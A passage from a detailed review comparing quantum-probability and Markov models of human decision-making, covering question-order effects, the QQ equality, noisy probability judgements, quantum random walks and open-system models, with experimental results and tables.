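| Probably bad faces, 2016 | four pairs | 0.98 to 1.01 |
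| Probably good faces, 2009 | 0.35 + 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Probably good faces, 2016 | four pairs | 0.86 to 0.92 |

The two-state quantum model fails badly wherever the experimenter told people the outcome. It also fails for faces that were probably good, where the sum was below 1 in every experiment. It passes for faces that were probably bad, but this is weak support because the task pushes the sum towards 1. Someone who attacked exactly as often as attacking was right would have rates of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1.

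The surprising result in the table comes from Croson's players, whose sum was close to 1 when they predicted the opponent's move instead of learning it. However, this is an average of two small experiments, and the correlations Busemeyer, Asano and Lu report for them imply sums of about 0.85 and 1.10.

This test does not apply to the four-state models of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the faces task, because double stochasticity constrains their whole four-by-four transition table. The rate of attacking after "bad" combines two starting states and two final ones, so the two attack rates can have any sum. To test double stochasticity in the larger table, an experimenter would have to put people into each combination of category and intended action, let them deliberate, and then record both again. Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky acknowledge that nobody had done this, and that their comparison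 of the four-state models was not exactly fair because the Markov model's constraint had been tested and the quantum model's had not. Their quantum model also used three free parameters for each set of four rates, which they called "not very impressive at this point".

### Predicting the opponent's move

Croson's experiments allow a sharper test of the law of total probability than experiments that reveal the opponent's move. When players learn the move, the law predicts only a range for the defection rate among players who don't know it. When players instead predict the move, the experimenter can count how many predict each option. If stating a prediction only reports a belief, the overall defection rate should be the same whether or not players are asked for one.

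In Croson's first experiment, players defected 45% of the time after predicting the other player's move and 22.5% of the time without making a prediction. In the second, which used different payoffs, the rates were 57.5% and 37.5%. This result is harder to dismiss than the effect of being told the move, because making a prediction gives players no new information. However, a Markov model in which questions change the state can still account for it.

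Tesar confirmed the effect in 2020 and added a condition in which players chose first and predicted afterwards. Players defected 35% of the time when they chose first and 58% when they predicted first. They also expected cooperation more often after choosing (52% of the time) than before (39%).

The effect can also go in the opposite direction. Blanco and colleagues (2014) used a game in which one player moves first and the other responds. If the first player defects, both receive 10. If the first player cooperates, both receive 14 when the second also cooperates, but the first receives only 7 when the second defects. Only 28% of first movers cooperated when they were asked nothing beforehand. The rate was 55% among players who first predicted how many of the nine others would cooperate as second movers, and 57% among players who were told the actual number.

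In both cases, making a prediction moved people towards the action that paid better given what they expected, which would fit a simple explanation, that the question made them think the game through. Players in the second game expected about 51% of second movers to cooperate, and at that rate cooperating earns 0.51 × 14 + 0.49 × 7 = 10.6 on average, slightly more than the 10 from defecting. In Croson's games defecting always earned more. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu also attribute the difference in direction to the difference in best response, but a quantum modeller still has to explain why the interference changes sign between games. They compared eight quantum models on five findings from such games, and none accounted for all five. Only one reproduced the result of Blanco and colleagues, and it had never been applied to the disjunction effect.

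### Two questions in either order

Asking two questions in both orders tests a stronger prediction of quantum theory. Let A be the matrix that keeps the part of a person's state that agrees with "yes" to the first question. The matrix I − A keeps the "no" part, where I is the matrix that leaves every state unchanged. B and I − B do the same for the second question. These matrices are projections, so applying one twice in a row has the same effect as applying it once (AA = A).

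A person in state ψ who hears question A first will say "yes" to both with probability |BAψ|², which equals ψ†ABAψ. Here ψ† is the list of amplitudes written as a row, with the sign of every i reversed. The probability of two "no" answers has the same form, with I − A and I − B in place of A and B. To get the probability of giving the same answer twice, one adds the two matrices in the middle:

ABA + (I − A)(I − B)(I − A) = I − A − B + AB + BA

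The right-hand side does not change if A and B trade places. The probability of giving the same answer to both questions must therefore be the same in both orders:

p(yes, yes) + p(no, no) with A first = p(yes, yes) + p(no, no) with B first

Under the QQ ("quantum question") equality, the answers to two yes-or-no questions may depend on their order, but if one order produces more pairs of "yes" answers, it must produce fewer pairs of "no" answers by the same amount. The equality holds for any state, any pair of projections and any number of dimensions. It also holds for a group of people who differ in all of these, because it holds for each of them.

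Costello and Watts (2017) summarize the evidence in *Mathematical invariants in people's probabilistic reasoning*. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 76% of respondents called Gore honest when his question came first and 66% when it came second, but the two sides of the equality differed by only 0.003. The best single result for the quantum approach comes from Wang, Solloway, Shiffrin and Busemeyer (2014), who found that the equality held across 72 national surveys in the United States, most of which showed significant order effects. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, and several classical models they tried did not satisfy it.

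The equality is informative only where the order affects the answers. The 2009 faces data also satisfy it. For narrow faces, 62.3% of answers paired "bad" with attack or "good" with withdraw when the category came first, and 62.2% did when the action came first. But the order hardly affected those answers, so almost any model would pass. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu report that Tesar's data, in which the order effects were large, also support the equality. The rates they give imply that prediction and choice matched about 69% of the time in one order and 63% in the other.

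Wang and colleagues challenged others to find a classical explanation. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder responded in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* (2018) with a class of models in which people may repeat a choice. In a minimal version, a share r of respondents repeat their first answer, while the rest answer both questions from fixed opinions, which match for a share s of them. The probability of two equal answers is then r + (1 − r)s, whichever question comes first, so the equality holds exactly.

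This model also produces order effects, because repeating pulls the second answer towards the first. Half of respondents called Clinton honest when his question came first. With r at one third, the model predicts that 67% will call Gore honest when his question comes second, and 59% will call Clinton honest when his does. The observed figures were 66% and 57%.

The minimal version can only bring two rates closer together. It satisfies the equality only if people are as likely to repeat a "no" as a "yes", or if the two kinds of mixed opinion are equally common. Classical probability doesn't require people to repeat both answers equally often, but a quantum model with projections must satisfy the equality. The surveys therefore still favour the quantum model in one respect, because it predicted the result, whereas the classical model was proposed afterwards. But they don't show that people's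 answers follow quantum rules, because ordinary repetition can produce the same pattern.

Quantum models with one state per answer face a stricter test. The chance of "yes" to B after "yes" to A must equal the chance of "yes" to A after "yes" to B, because both are the squared overlap of the same two states. The faces data clearly violate this equality. Students attacked 63% of the narrow faces they had just called bad, but called bad 85% of the narrow faces they had just decided to attack. Townsend and colleagues suspected, however, that people settle the category first even when they report it second, which would weaken this comparison. The rates reported for Tesar's players come much closer to equality, implying values between about 0.62 and 0.72 for four probabilities that should all be equal.

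Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, applied question-order tests to the quantum explanation of the Linda problem. That explanation treats "feminist" and "bank teller" as questions that a person cannot settle at the same time, so the order in which people answer them should matter in the ways quantum theory allows. They describe three ways to test this and conclude that the main quantum models of the fallacy fail. A model can therefore pass tests on opinion-poll data and still be wrong about the judgements that first attracted psychologists to quantum probability.

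### Noisy judgements with classical probabilities

Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, tested a classical rival on judgements of probability. In their model, people estimate how likely an event is by sampling memories and counting those that contain it. Each memory has a chance d of being misread, in either direction. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

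(1 − 2d)P + d

With d = 0.1, an event with a probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%. Noise pulls every estimate towards 50%.

To explain why most people get the Linda problem wrong, Costello and colleagues also assume that people misread combinations of events more often than single events. If Linda has a 5% probability of being a bank teller and a 4% probability of being a feminist bank teller, and the error rates are 0.10 and 0.15 respectively, the average estimates are 14% and 17.8%, so the less likely description seems more likely.

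The sharpest tests use sums that must be zero in classical probability. In the simplest version of the model, with equal noise throughout, each estimate contributes an error d. These errors cancel when the sum has equal numbers of added and subtracted estimates, and one d remains when there is one extra added estimate, whatever the events are. In the quantum model of Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues, only an interference term, δ, can make a sum differ from zero. The table shows the predictions when people consider A before B, and averages from an experiment that Costello and Watts report.

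| Sum | Noise model | Quantum model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) − p(A or B) | 0 | δ | 0.01 |
| p(A and B) + p(A and not B) − p(A) | d | 0 | 0.26 |
| p(A and B) + p(not A and B) − p(B) | d | −δ | 0.23 |

No value of δ fits these numbers. If people consider B first, the last two quantum predictions trade places, which doesn't help.

In one of the experiments that Costello and colleagues analysed, 66 people judged probabilities for nine pairs of weather events. For cloudy and icy weather, four sums with one extra estimate were between 0.21 and 0.24. A fifth sum had two extra estimates, so the noise model predicts that it should be about twice as large, and it was 0.46. The quantum model requires this fifth sum to be zero, even for events that people cannot consider together, but it ranged from 0.38 to 0.67 across the nine pairs.

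In another experiment, 83 students in Ireland judged twelve pairs of weather events, such as cloudy and sleety. They rated the combination as more likely than its less likely part in 37% to 66% of cases, depending on the pair. The quantum model predicts that such errors will be rare when people have often experienced the two events together and judge both from the same knowledge, as they do with weather. The one pair for which the researchers found signs of incompatibility had the lowest error rate. Two further experiments used pairs in which one event causes the other. The quantum model allows frequent errors only when the combination is compared with the effect, but people made them equally often when it was compared with the cause.

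These results count strongly against a quantum model whose answers are right on average. They count less against quantum probability itself, because a modeller could add the same misreading to a quantum model, which could then account for the two positive sums. But the first sum would still equal δ, slightly reduced by the noise. That sum is close to zero for every pair of events the researchers tested, so interference would explain almost nothing about these judgements.

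The noise model also has a difficulty, because its two successes depend on slightly different versions of it. It needs extra noise for combinations to explain error rates above 50%, but with that extra noise the first sum is exactly zero only when p(A) and p(B) add up to 1.

### How each side changed its models

Classical modellers no longer assume that answering a question leaves a person unchanged. Costello and Watts's original noise model had no order effects, so they now let the first question influence which memories people sample for the second. They report that the revised model accounts for both the QQ equality and the sums above. For the faces task, a model with a separate state for people who don't categorize could fit any result. Fisher and colleagues' rule about reversals is more restrictive, but like the separate state, it was proposed after the data were collected.

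When quantum modellers moved from two states to four, their models no longer had to pass the simple test of double stochasticity, but they still had to satisfy a lower limit on the unknown rate. The 1992 and Indiana Prisoner's Dilemma data violate this limit, while the faces data satisfy it easily. Probability estimates no longer have to be free of noise in the model of Huang and colleagues, because it includes a Markov process.

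In a quantum model, if a person answers question A, then B, then A again, the collapse caused by B can erase the first answer. In a two-state model with an overlap of 0.66, roughly what Tesar's rates suggest, a player who predicts, chooses and predicts again would repeat the first prediction only 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of the time. People seem unlikely to forget so quickly what they have just said. Busemeyer, Asano and Lu list this sequence as an experiment still to be done.

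Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgement and decision*, accept that projections cannot combine order effects with memory for earlier answers. They replace projections with quantum instruments, a more general rule from physics for how a measurement changes a state, which can preserve a record of what the person said. The proof of the QQ equality relies on projections, so a model with instruments satisfies the equality only if the modeller builds it to, much as the repeat-choice model needs people to repeat "yes" and "no" equally often.

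## Following a judgement over time

The Markov and quantum equations both describe how a state changes from moment to moment, but most of the experiments above did not control when people answered. A more direct test is to interrupt people at set times while they are still forming a judgement, which researchers have done with moving dots, gift cards and gambles. An early answer can change later ones, which should not happen under a simple Markov model. But the quantum model did not always predict the answers better. In one experiment, its overall advantage disappeared when the researchers added a standard feature of classical theories to the Markov model.

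### A walk along a scale of evidence

In *Quantum dynamics of human decision-making*, Busemeyer, Wang and Townsend (2006) built a quantum version of the random walk, a model that psychologists have long used for quick decisions. Suppose a radar operator has to decide whether a blip is an enemy missile or noise. The model places the operator's evidence on a scale of 51 states from −25 to +25, where positive numbers favour a missile. The evidence starts near zero, and new information moves it up or down.

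In the Markov version, the evidence is always at one point on the scale and moves one step at a time. Its drift, μ, is its average speed, and its diffusion, σ², determines how quickly the possible positions spread out. The evidence steps up at a rate of (σ² + μ)/2 and down at (σ² − μ)/2. With σ² = 2.25 and μ = 0.15, for example, these rates are 1.2 and 1.05 steps per unit of time. A single path is jagged, but the average over many trials climbs steadily until most paths are near the top of the scale. With many small steps, this walk becomes the drift diffusion model.

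The quantum version spreads amplitude over the same 51 states, and its Hamiltonian also links only neighbouring states. Diffusion again controls how fast the amplitude spreads. Drift works like a slope that pushes the whole wave towards one end, where it bounces back.

This makes it possible to distinguish indifference from ambivalence. An indifferent operator starts near zero. An operator made ambivalent by a tip from an informant who may be lying starts with half the probability at each end of the scale. In one of the paper's examples, the quantum operator reports a missile 16% of the time after starting at the bottom of the scale, 18% after starting at the top, and 13% after starting ambivalent. A Markov model with the first two rates would have to give 17% for the third. The quantum rate is lower because waves from the two ends interfere.

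If people can answer whenever they like, the models also need a rule for when deliberation stops. The Markov walk stops when the evidence first reaches a threshold. A quantum walk has no definite position, so Busemeyer and colleagues assumed that people repeatedly check whether they have reached a decision. Each check gives one choice, the other choice or no decision. If there is no decision, the amplitudes beyond the thresholds drop to zero and the walk continues from the remaining amplitudes.

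The model therefore needs a checking interval, which was 10 milliseconds in the 2006 fits. Its length affects the predictions. When the interval is very short, the chance of finding a decision at any one check is proportional to the square of the interval, so checking twice as often roughly halves the predicted decision rate.

The 2006 paper fitted both walks to response times from an earlier experiment, in which people were told to answer either quickly or accurately. Each model had three parameters per condition: drift, diffusion and a fixed time for everything except the decision, such as pressing the button.

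| Condition and measure | Observed | Markov | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: error rate | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Speed: median time for correct answers | 395 ms | 388 ms | 379 ms |
| Speed: median time for errors | 417 ms | 388 ms | 369 ms |
| Accuracy: error rate | 5.1% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| Accuracy: median time for correct answers | 503 ms | 508 ms | 479 ms |
| Accuracy: median time for errors | 539 ms | 507 ms | 449 ms |

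The Markov model fitted better in both conditions, and its misfit was about half the quantum model's or less. People took longer to give wrong answers than correct ones. The Markov model predicted almost no difference, and the quantum model predicted that wrong answers would be faster. Both models were simpler than the ones researchers normally use. Classical modellers usually let drift and starting point vary from trial to trial, which allows errors to be either slower or faster than correct answers.

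The quantum walk also predicts several peaks in the distribution of response times, because the wave reaches the threshold, recedes and returns, whereas a single Markov walk predicts one. Researchers often smooth response-time data, which could hide small extra peaks. Finding such peaks would not be conclusive evidence for the quantum walk, because they could also come from people using several strategies or working in stages.

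In *Response Time Distributions in Partially-Coherent Quantum Walk Models for Simple Decision Tasks*, Fuss and Navarro later studied quantum walks that gradually lose their interference. Busemeyer and colleagues reported in a 2020 review that such a walk fitted response times in a perceptual task better than a simple diffusion model did. They consider it too early to say which approach is more promising for response times. Malaiya, Warren and Golden (2024) used a quantum walk to estimate how a person's confidence changes before they answer, though the accuracy of these estimates depends on how good the model is.

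Confidence is harder for the simplest Markov walk to explain. If people always stop at the same threshold, their evidence is equally strong on every trial, so their confidence should never vary. In the quantum walk, a choice leaves amplitude on all the states beyond the threshold, so a range of ratings can follow. Classical theories can also explain the range if people continue to collect evidence after choosing and use it to judge their confidence. *Post choice information integration* (2014) describes a family of such theories and reports experiments designed to test them against theories in which confidence depends only on the evidence behind the choice. Evidence that arrives after a choice also makes the clearest test of the quantum walk possible.

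### Choosing first and rating later

In 2015 Peter Kvam, Timothy Pleskac, Shuli Yu and Jerome Busemeyer published the best-known test of this kind. Participants watched a cloud of dots in which 2%, 4%, 8% or 16% moved together to the left or right while the rest moved at random. The lower this percentage, called the coherence, the harder the task. Participants responded when they heard a tone after half a second. In half the blocks they chose left or right, and in the other half they clicked a mouse button that the experimenters had specified in advance. The dots kept moving, and at a second tone up to 1.5 seconds later, participants rated how confident they were that the dots were moving right, from 0% (certainly left) to 100% (certainly right).

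Packham (2015) reports in *New model describes cognitive decision making as the collapse of a quantum superstate* that only nine people took part, but each completed 112 blocks of 24 trials over five sessions. These 2,688 trials per person were enough to test for an effect in each individual.

A Markov walk predicts the same overall distribution of confidence whether or not people choose first. Let φ be the starting list of probabilities. The matrix T₁ carries it forward to the first tone, and T₂ carries it from there to the second. The matrices L and R keep only the probabilities on the left and right halves of the scale, and M keeps only the states that give a particular rating. The probability of that rating after a choice, adding up both choices, is the sum of the entries in

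M T₂ L T₁ φ + M T₂ R T₁ φ = M T₂ (L + R) T₁ φ = M T₂ T₁ φ

The last step uses the fact that L and R together keep all of the probability. The right-hand side describes someone who never made a choice, so the two conditions must match. This is the law of total probability applied to a process that unfolds over time. The drift and diffusion can change after the first tone, as long as the change doesn't depend on whether the person made a choice or just clicked.

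The same equation holds for the quantum model's amplitudes if T₁ and T₂ are replaced by unitary matrices, which keep the squared amplitudes summing to 1. But when the model squares the amplitudes to get probabilities, the left and right parts interfere only if people did not choose first.

The quantum model predicts no interference if the judgement does not move along the scale after the choice. Each rating then comes entirely from the left half or entirely from the right half, so the two halves cannot interfere. This restriction is useful because researchers can check separately whether a participant kept using the evidence.

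Participants gave less extreme and more accurate confidence ratings after choosing than after clicking. The difference was significant for the group and for six of the nine participants. The other three showed no credible sign of using the evidence that arrived after the first tone, so the quantum model would not predict interference for them. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the model is compatible with a participant who shows no effect.

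The researchers also fitted both kinds of walk with equal numbers of parameters and compared them using Bayes factors. *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring* (Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac, 2019) reports that the result strongly favoured the quantum model for seven of the nine participants. Their 2020 review instead reports that the quantum model fitted better for all nine, even against Markov models adjusted to produce interference.

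The experiment rules out a Markov walk in which a choice only reflects the current evidence, but not one in which choosing changes what people do next. Clicking a specified button controls for hand movement, but not for the mental effort of deciding. People who have just made a choice might pay less attention to the dots that follow, which could make their later ratings less extreme. The more familiar idea that people become more confident in whatever they have chosen predicts the opposite of the observed difference. According to the 2019 paper, Kvam and colleagues tried a wide range of such additions to the Markov model, and none accounted for their results.

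The quantum model predicts only that some difference will occur when processing continues. Because the wave oscillates, the direction of that difference depends on the parameters and on when people give their rating.

Kvam and colleagues treat choosing left or right as a coarse reading of the same scale that people later use to rate their confidence. *On the use of discrete-time quantum walks in decision theory* calls this "somewhat artificial", since picking one of two options and giving a number may be different kinds of task. If so, the choice may not collapse the state onto one half of the scale, and the model would need a different rule for how the choice affects later ratings.

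In research on category learning, Epping and Busemeyer used the two models' different predictions to try to tell apart the mental systems that people may use to sort things into categories.

### Two ratings and a new interval

The 2019 experiment tested whether a rating interferes with a later rating in the way a choice does. Eleven participants each completed about 1,000 trials with the same kind of dots, and on each trial they rated the direction of movement twice. The ratings came at 0.5 and 1.5 seconds in the first condition, 1.5 and 2.5 seconds in the second, and 0.5 and 2.5 seconds in the third.

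In the first two conditions, people give a rating at 1.5 seconds, but in the first they have already given an earlier one. Any Markov walk in which giving a rating doesn't change the evidence predicts the same distribution of ratings at 1.5 seconds in both conditions. The researchers grouped the ratings into low, medium and high and tested for a difference at each level of coherence. Only the test at 2% coherence was significant at the 5% level. Adding the four tests together gives a p-value of about 0.015, which is some evidence of interference, but much weaker than in 2015. Only three of the eleven participants showed significant effects, all at low coherence.

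Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac suggest that a rating commits people less firmly than a choice and so produces less of a collapse. But the 2019 experiment also had a weaker control. People in its second condition did nothing before their rating at 1.5 seconds, whereas in 2015 people who didn't choose still had to click a button at the first tone. Any difference in 2019 could therefore come from the interruption, even though the dots moved entirely at random while people entered their ratings.

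The more informative part of the experiment used the generalization criterion. The researchers fitted drift and diffusion to each person's ratings in the first two conditions, separately for each coherence level. They then used those values, unchanged, to predict the pairs of ratings in the third condition.

They first compared the quantum model with a Markov model whose drift was the same on every trial. They then let the Markov model's drift vary around an average from trial to trial, which added one parameter. Each entry in the table is the Markov model's misfit for the new interval minus the quantum model's, summed over the eleven participants, so positive numbers favour the quantum model.

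| Coherence | Against Markov with fixed drift | Against Markov with variable drift |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 350 | 74 |
| 4% | 306 | 30 |
| 8% | 260 | −160 |
| 16% | 40 | −160 |
| **Total** | **956** | **−216** |

The quantum model beat the Markov model with fixed drift at every level, by a total of 956. It trailed the Markov model with variable drift by a total of 216, doing better at 2% and 4% but much worse at 8% and 16%. Even at 4%, it predicted better for only five of the eleven participants, but its leads for those five outweighed its deficits for the other six.

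Variable drift is a normal part of classical models because some random displays happen to contain more useful motion than others, and people's attention varies. The next table shows why variable drift helped so much. It gives the percentage of trials with each combination of first and second ratings in the third condition.

| Coherence and pair of ratings | Observed | Markov, fixed drift | Quantum | Markov, variable drift |
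|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%: low both times | 20 | 9 | 14 | 24 |
| 2%: medium both times | 23 | 30 | 31 | 20 |
| 2%: high both times | 32 | 15 | 25 | 32 |
| 2%: from low to high or high to low | 12 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 8%: low both times | 12 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 8%: medium both times | 18 | 24 | 26 | 18 |
| 8%: high both times | 50 | 30 | 36 | 49 |
| 8%: from low to high or high to low | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

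People's ratings clustered near the two ends and the middle of the scale. With fixed drift, a Markov walk produces one hump of probability that moves and widens, so it cannot easily put many ratings at both ends. The quantum wave spreads to both ends more readily. A Markov walk whose drift varies between trials can do so too, because the evidence moves strongly one way on some trials and the other way on others.

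The variable-drift model does less well when people change their minds completely. On a trial with strong drift, the evidence keeps moving in the same direction, so the model predicts that only 2% of trials will go from one extreme to the other. At 2% coherence, 12% did, and the quantum model's prediction of 7% was closer. At 8% coherence, such reversals were less common, and the quantum model's main error was predicting far too few trials with two high ratings. This may be why the better model depended on task difficulty.

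In their 2020 review, Busemeyer and colleagues offer another explanation, that easier judgements take a more classical form. When the evidence is strong, most of the amplitude is already on the correct side, so a collapse that removes the rest changes little. This would explain why interference fades at high coherence, but not why the quantum model underestimated the number of consistently high ratings.

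Neither model accounts for all the results. Letting drift vary does not create interference in a Markov model, because the equality between conditions holds for each value of drift and so for any average of them. Any interference at 2% therefore counts against both Markov models. However, the researchers let drift vary only in the Markov model, so the final comparison did not use matched models. A quantum model with variable drift might also have predicted the consistent ratings better.

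The researchers had originally designed this experiment to test the temporal Bell inequality, a constraint on how often answers change. Suppose someone looks at an ambiguous drawing of a cube that seems to point either up or down, and reports which they see at two of three possible times. If the cube has a definite orientation for them at every moment, any difference between the first and third times must involve a change between the first and second or between the second and third. Writing c for the probability of a change between two times, this gives

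c(first, second) + c(second, third) ≥ c(first, third)

In a simple two-state quantum model, the probability of a change can grow as the squared sine of an angle that increases steadily with time. If each interval adds 30 degrees, the two short intervals each give 0.25 and the long one gives 0.75, which violates the inequality. Markov models must satisfy the inequality if reporting at one time doesn't alter the later process. The 2019 results were inconclusive, mainly because the inequality applies to choices and the experiment collected ratings. Other researchers have found some preliminary support for violations in how people see the cube.

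### Ratings for oneself and for friends

In the next comparison, the question changes between the two ratings. For *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements measured by rating scales*, Wang and Busemeyer (2016) had 131 students watch twelve public service announcements. The students rated how effective each one was for themselves and for their friends, in random order, on a scale from 1 to 9. They rated the announcements 0.50 points more effective for themselves than for their friends when they answered for themselves first, and 0.23 points more effective when they answered for their friends first.

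Both models used 99 states, eleven for each point on the rating scale. Each model had a drift and a diffusion parameter for judgements about oneself, another pair for judgements about friends, and a fifth parameter for trials on which students chose the middle rating twice. With these five parameters, the quantum model accounted for 90% of the variation in how often each pair of ratings occurred, compared with 54% for the Markov model. But the Markov model reached 92% when the researchers fitted it to each question order separately.

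This happens because the Markov model uses the same matrix for a question whether it is asked first or second. A person answers the first question and then walks on from that answer using the second question's matrix. When both orders are fitted together, each matrix has to spread ratings over the whole scale for a first judgement, yet usually keep a second judgement close to the first. About six in ten pairs of ratings were identical, but at the fitted values the second walk alone would spread ratings by about 2.6 points if the ends of the scale are ignored. When fitted to a single order, the model can use a wide walk for the first question and a narrow one for the second.

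The quantum model reverses the first walk, which returns the state towards neutral, and then applies the walk for the second question. If an announcement affected people and their friends in exactly the same way, these two steps would cancel and the second rating would repeat the first. The fitted values for the two questions were similar, so the model predicts many identical ratings. A classical walk usually cannot be reversed, because the reversed matrix would contain negative probabilities.

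So the quantum model's better fit mostly reflects how close the second rating stays to the first. A non-quantum account in which people start from their first answer and adjust it slightly would produce the same pattern. Wang and Busemeyer suggest repairing the Markov model by letting the state partly decay back to neutral after the first answer, but this would leave the second walk as wide as before. A model in which people move less on the second question than on the first might do better, and would also need only one more parameter.

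The quantum model also explained little of the order effect that motivated the experiment. It predicted that students would rate themselves higher than their friends by 0.11 points when they rated themselves first and by 0.08 points when they rated their friends first. This difference of 0.03 points is about a tenth of the observed order effect of 0.27 points.

### Preferences that rise and fall

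The most distinctive prediction of a quantum walk is that the average judgement should keep oscillating. In the 2009 model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, people are assumed to decide by the first peak, at about two seconds, so later swings would not affect their choices. Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac (2021), in *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model*, looked for these swings by asking people about their preferences after much longer delays.

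In the first experiment, 118 students compared pairs of restaurant gift cards. After five seconds, one group chose a card and the other clicked a specified button. Between 3 and 45 seconds later, both groups rated how strongly they preferred one card to the other. The analysis included only the 105 students who passed an attention check, and it used the strength of their preference, from 0 to 30, but not which card they preferred.

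Nine seconds after the first response, preferences were 1.25 points weaker among people who had chosen than among those who had not. At 18 seconds they were 1.70 points stronger. A standard Markov model predicts that the average preference is the same with and without a choice and moves steadily towards the preferred option. The quantum model predicts swings in both groups, with smaller ones after a choice because the collapse removes some of the uncertainty. The first experiment fits the quantum prediction, since average strength varied by 3.5 points among people who had chosen and 5.3 points among those who had not.

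The second experiment used pairs of gambles, and its 62 participants each completed both kinds of trial. Preferences again seemed to rise and fall. Choosing weakened them at some delays and strengthened them at others, but only by 0.4 points at most on a 10-point scale. The estimated average strength also varied more after a choice (1.07 points) than without one (0.56 points), the opposite of what happened in the first experiment. Kvam and colleagues still conclude from a separate analysis that the oscillations were slightly larger without a choice.

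That analysis fitted a fifth-order polynomial, a curve that can change direction up to four times. The first experiment had only six delays, so the curve could pass exactly through all six averages, including any chance variation in them. The researchers treat non-zero values for its higher-order terms as evidence of oscillation, but a curve that rises steadily and then levels off can also have such terms. A second analysis, which assumed less about the shape of the curve, gives better support for oscillation. It also found that the two conditions differed in one direction during some periods and in the opposite direction during others.

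The measure also limits the conclusion. It leaves out which option people prefer, so it can show that preferences weakened and strengthened, but not whether anyone switched from one favourite to the other. In addition, a group average will oscillate only if people's preferences strengthen and weaken at roughly the same time, which seems unlikely for people who differ in how fast they think.

Studies of cognitive dissonance from the 1960s and 1970s found a similar pattern, in which people sometimes liked an option less shortly after choosing it and more later on. Those changes took place over minutes, up to about an hour, and regret followed by an effort to justify the choice could explain them. Preferences could also swing as attention moves between a restaurant's price and its quality. Kvam and colleagues object that this account doesn't predict how many swings will occur or when, or explain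 why a choice should affect them. The quantum model links the swings to the choice, but it also needs the data to determine when they happen.

### Models that lose their interference

Neither pure model fitted the preference data well. The Markov model couldn't produce the swings or the effect of choosing, and the quantum model didn't reproduce the gradual strengthening of preferences in the second experiment. Kvam and colleagues therefore combined the two in an open-system model, which Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo had used for the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Application of Quantum—Markov Open System Models to Human Cognition and Decision* (Busemeyer, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains how to build such models for psychology.

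Instead of a list of amplitudes, an open-system model uses a table called a density matrix, written ρ. For a person with equal amplitudes on two states, and for a person who is definitely in one of two equally likely states, the tables are

| | Superposition: first state | Superposition: second state | Classical mixture: first state | Classical mixture: second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
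| Second state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The entries on the diagonal are the probabilities of the two answers, which are the same in both cases. The other entries make interference possible, and in a classical mixture they are zero. The density matrix changes according to

dρ/dt = −i(1 − w)(Hρ − ρH) + w · N(ρ)

The first part is the Schrödinger equation rewritten for a density matrix. The second part, N, moves probability between states as a Markov process does and can also shrink the off-diagonal entries. The weight w, like α in the Prisoner's Dilemma model, runs from 0 (purely quantum) to 1 (purely classical). In psychology, the environment that produces the second part would be something like background noise in a person's thinking.

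The paper illustrates this with a walk over 101 levels of evidence. In the pure quantum model, the average evidence swings between 0.50 and 0.75 forever, while in the Markov model it rises steadily to 0.86. With w at 0.5, the average in the open system oscillates and then settles, at 0.86 in one version and 0.82 in another. Averaging the predictions of the two separate models would not settle this way, because the quantum half would keep oscillating.

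The two versions differ in the numbers they put into N, and each has drawbacks. One uses the intensity matrix K, which makes the model exactly Markov when w is 1. But it could predict negative probabilities, and its N has no direct effect on the off-diagonal entries, so it does not remove interference in the way that motivates the model. The other uses transition probabilities over a short period. This keeps the probabilities valid and makes N shrink the off-diagonal entries, but it adds a parameter and changes the model's time scale. Some interference can still remain, because the quantum part keeps creating it. In the paper's two-state example, the off-diagonal entries settle at zero only if the two answers are equally likely in the Markov part.

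An open-system model also has more freedom to fit data. Kvam and colleagues used three parameters in each pure model: drift, diffusion and the rate at which people stop thinking about the options. Their open system had six: a drift and a diffusion for each of its two parts, a single stopping rate and the weight. In the first experiment, they fitted the models to twelve numbers, the average ratings at six delays in two conditions. Since the open system includes both pure models as special cases, its best fit can never be worse than theirs. It still scored better after a penalty for the extra parameters, but the researchers did not test it on delays they had left out of the fit.

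The estimated weight on the Markov part was 0.23 for gift cards and 0.64 for gambles, and Busemeyer, Zhang and colleagues put it at about 0.7 in applications up to 2020. A weight between 0 and 1 means that neither pure model was enough. It doesn't show that the missing part has to be quantum, because the alternatives that Kvam and colleagues fitted to the preference data didn't include a Markov model in which choosing changes the later process.

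The dot experiment from 2019 is a harder test because an open system would have to beat the Markov model with variable drift on the interval the researchers had held back. The quantum model did better with difficult displays and the Markov model with easy ones. To explain this, Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac say they would have to speculate that the dots' coherence affects how quickly interference disappears. If a modeller fixed that relation using some levels of coherence and then predicted the ratings at another, the extra parameters would no longer guarantee a good fit.
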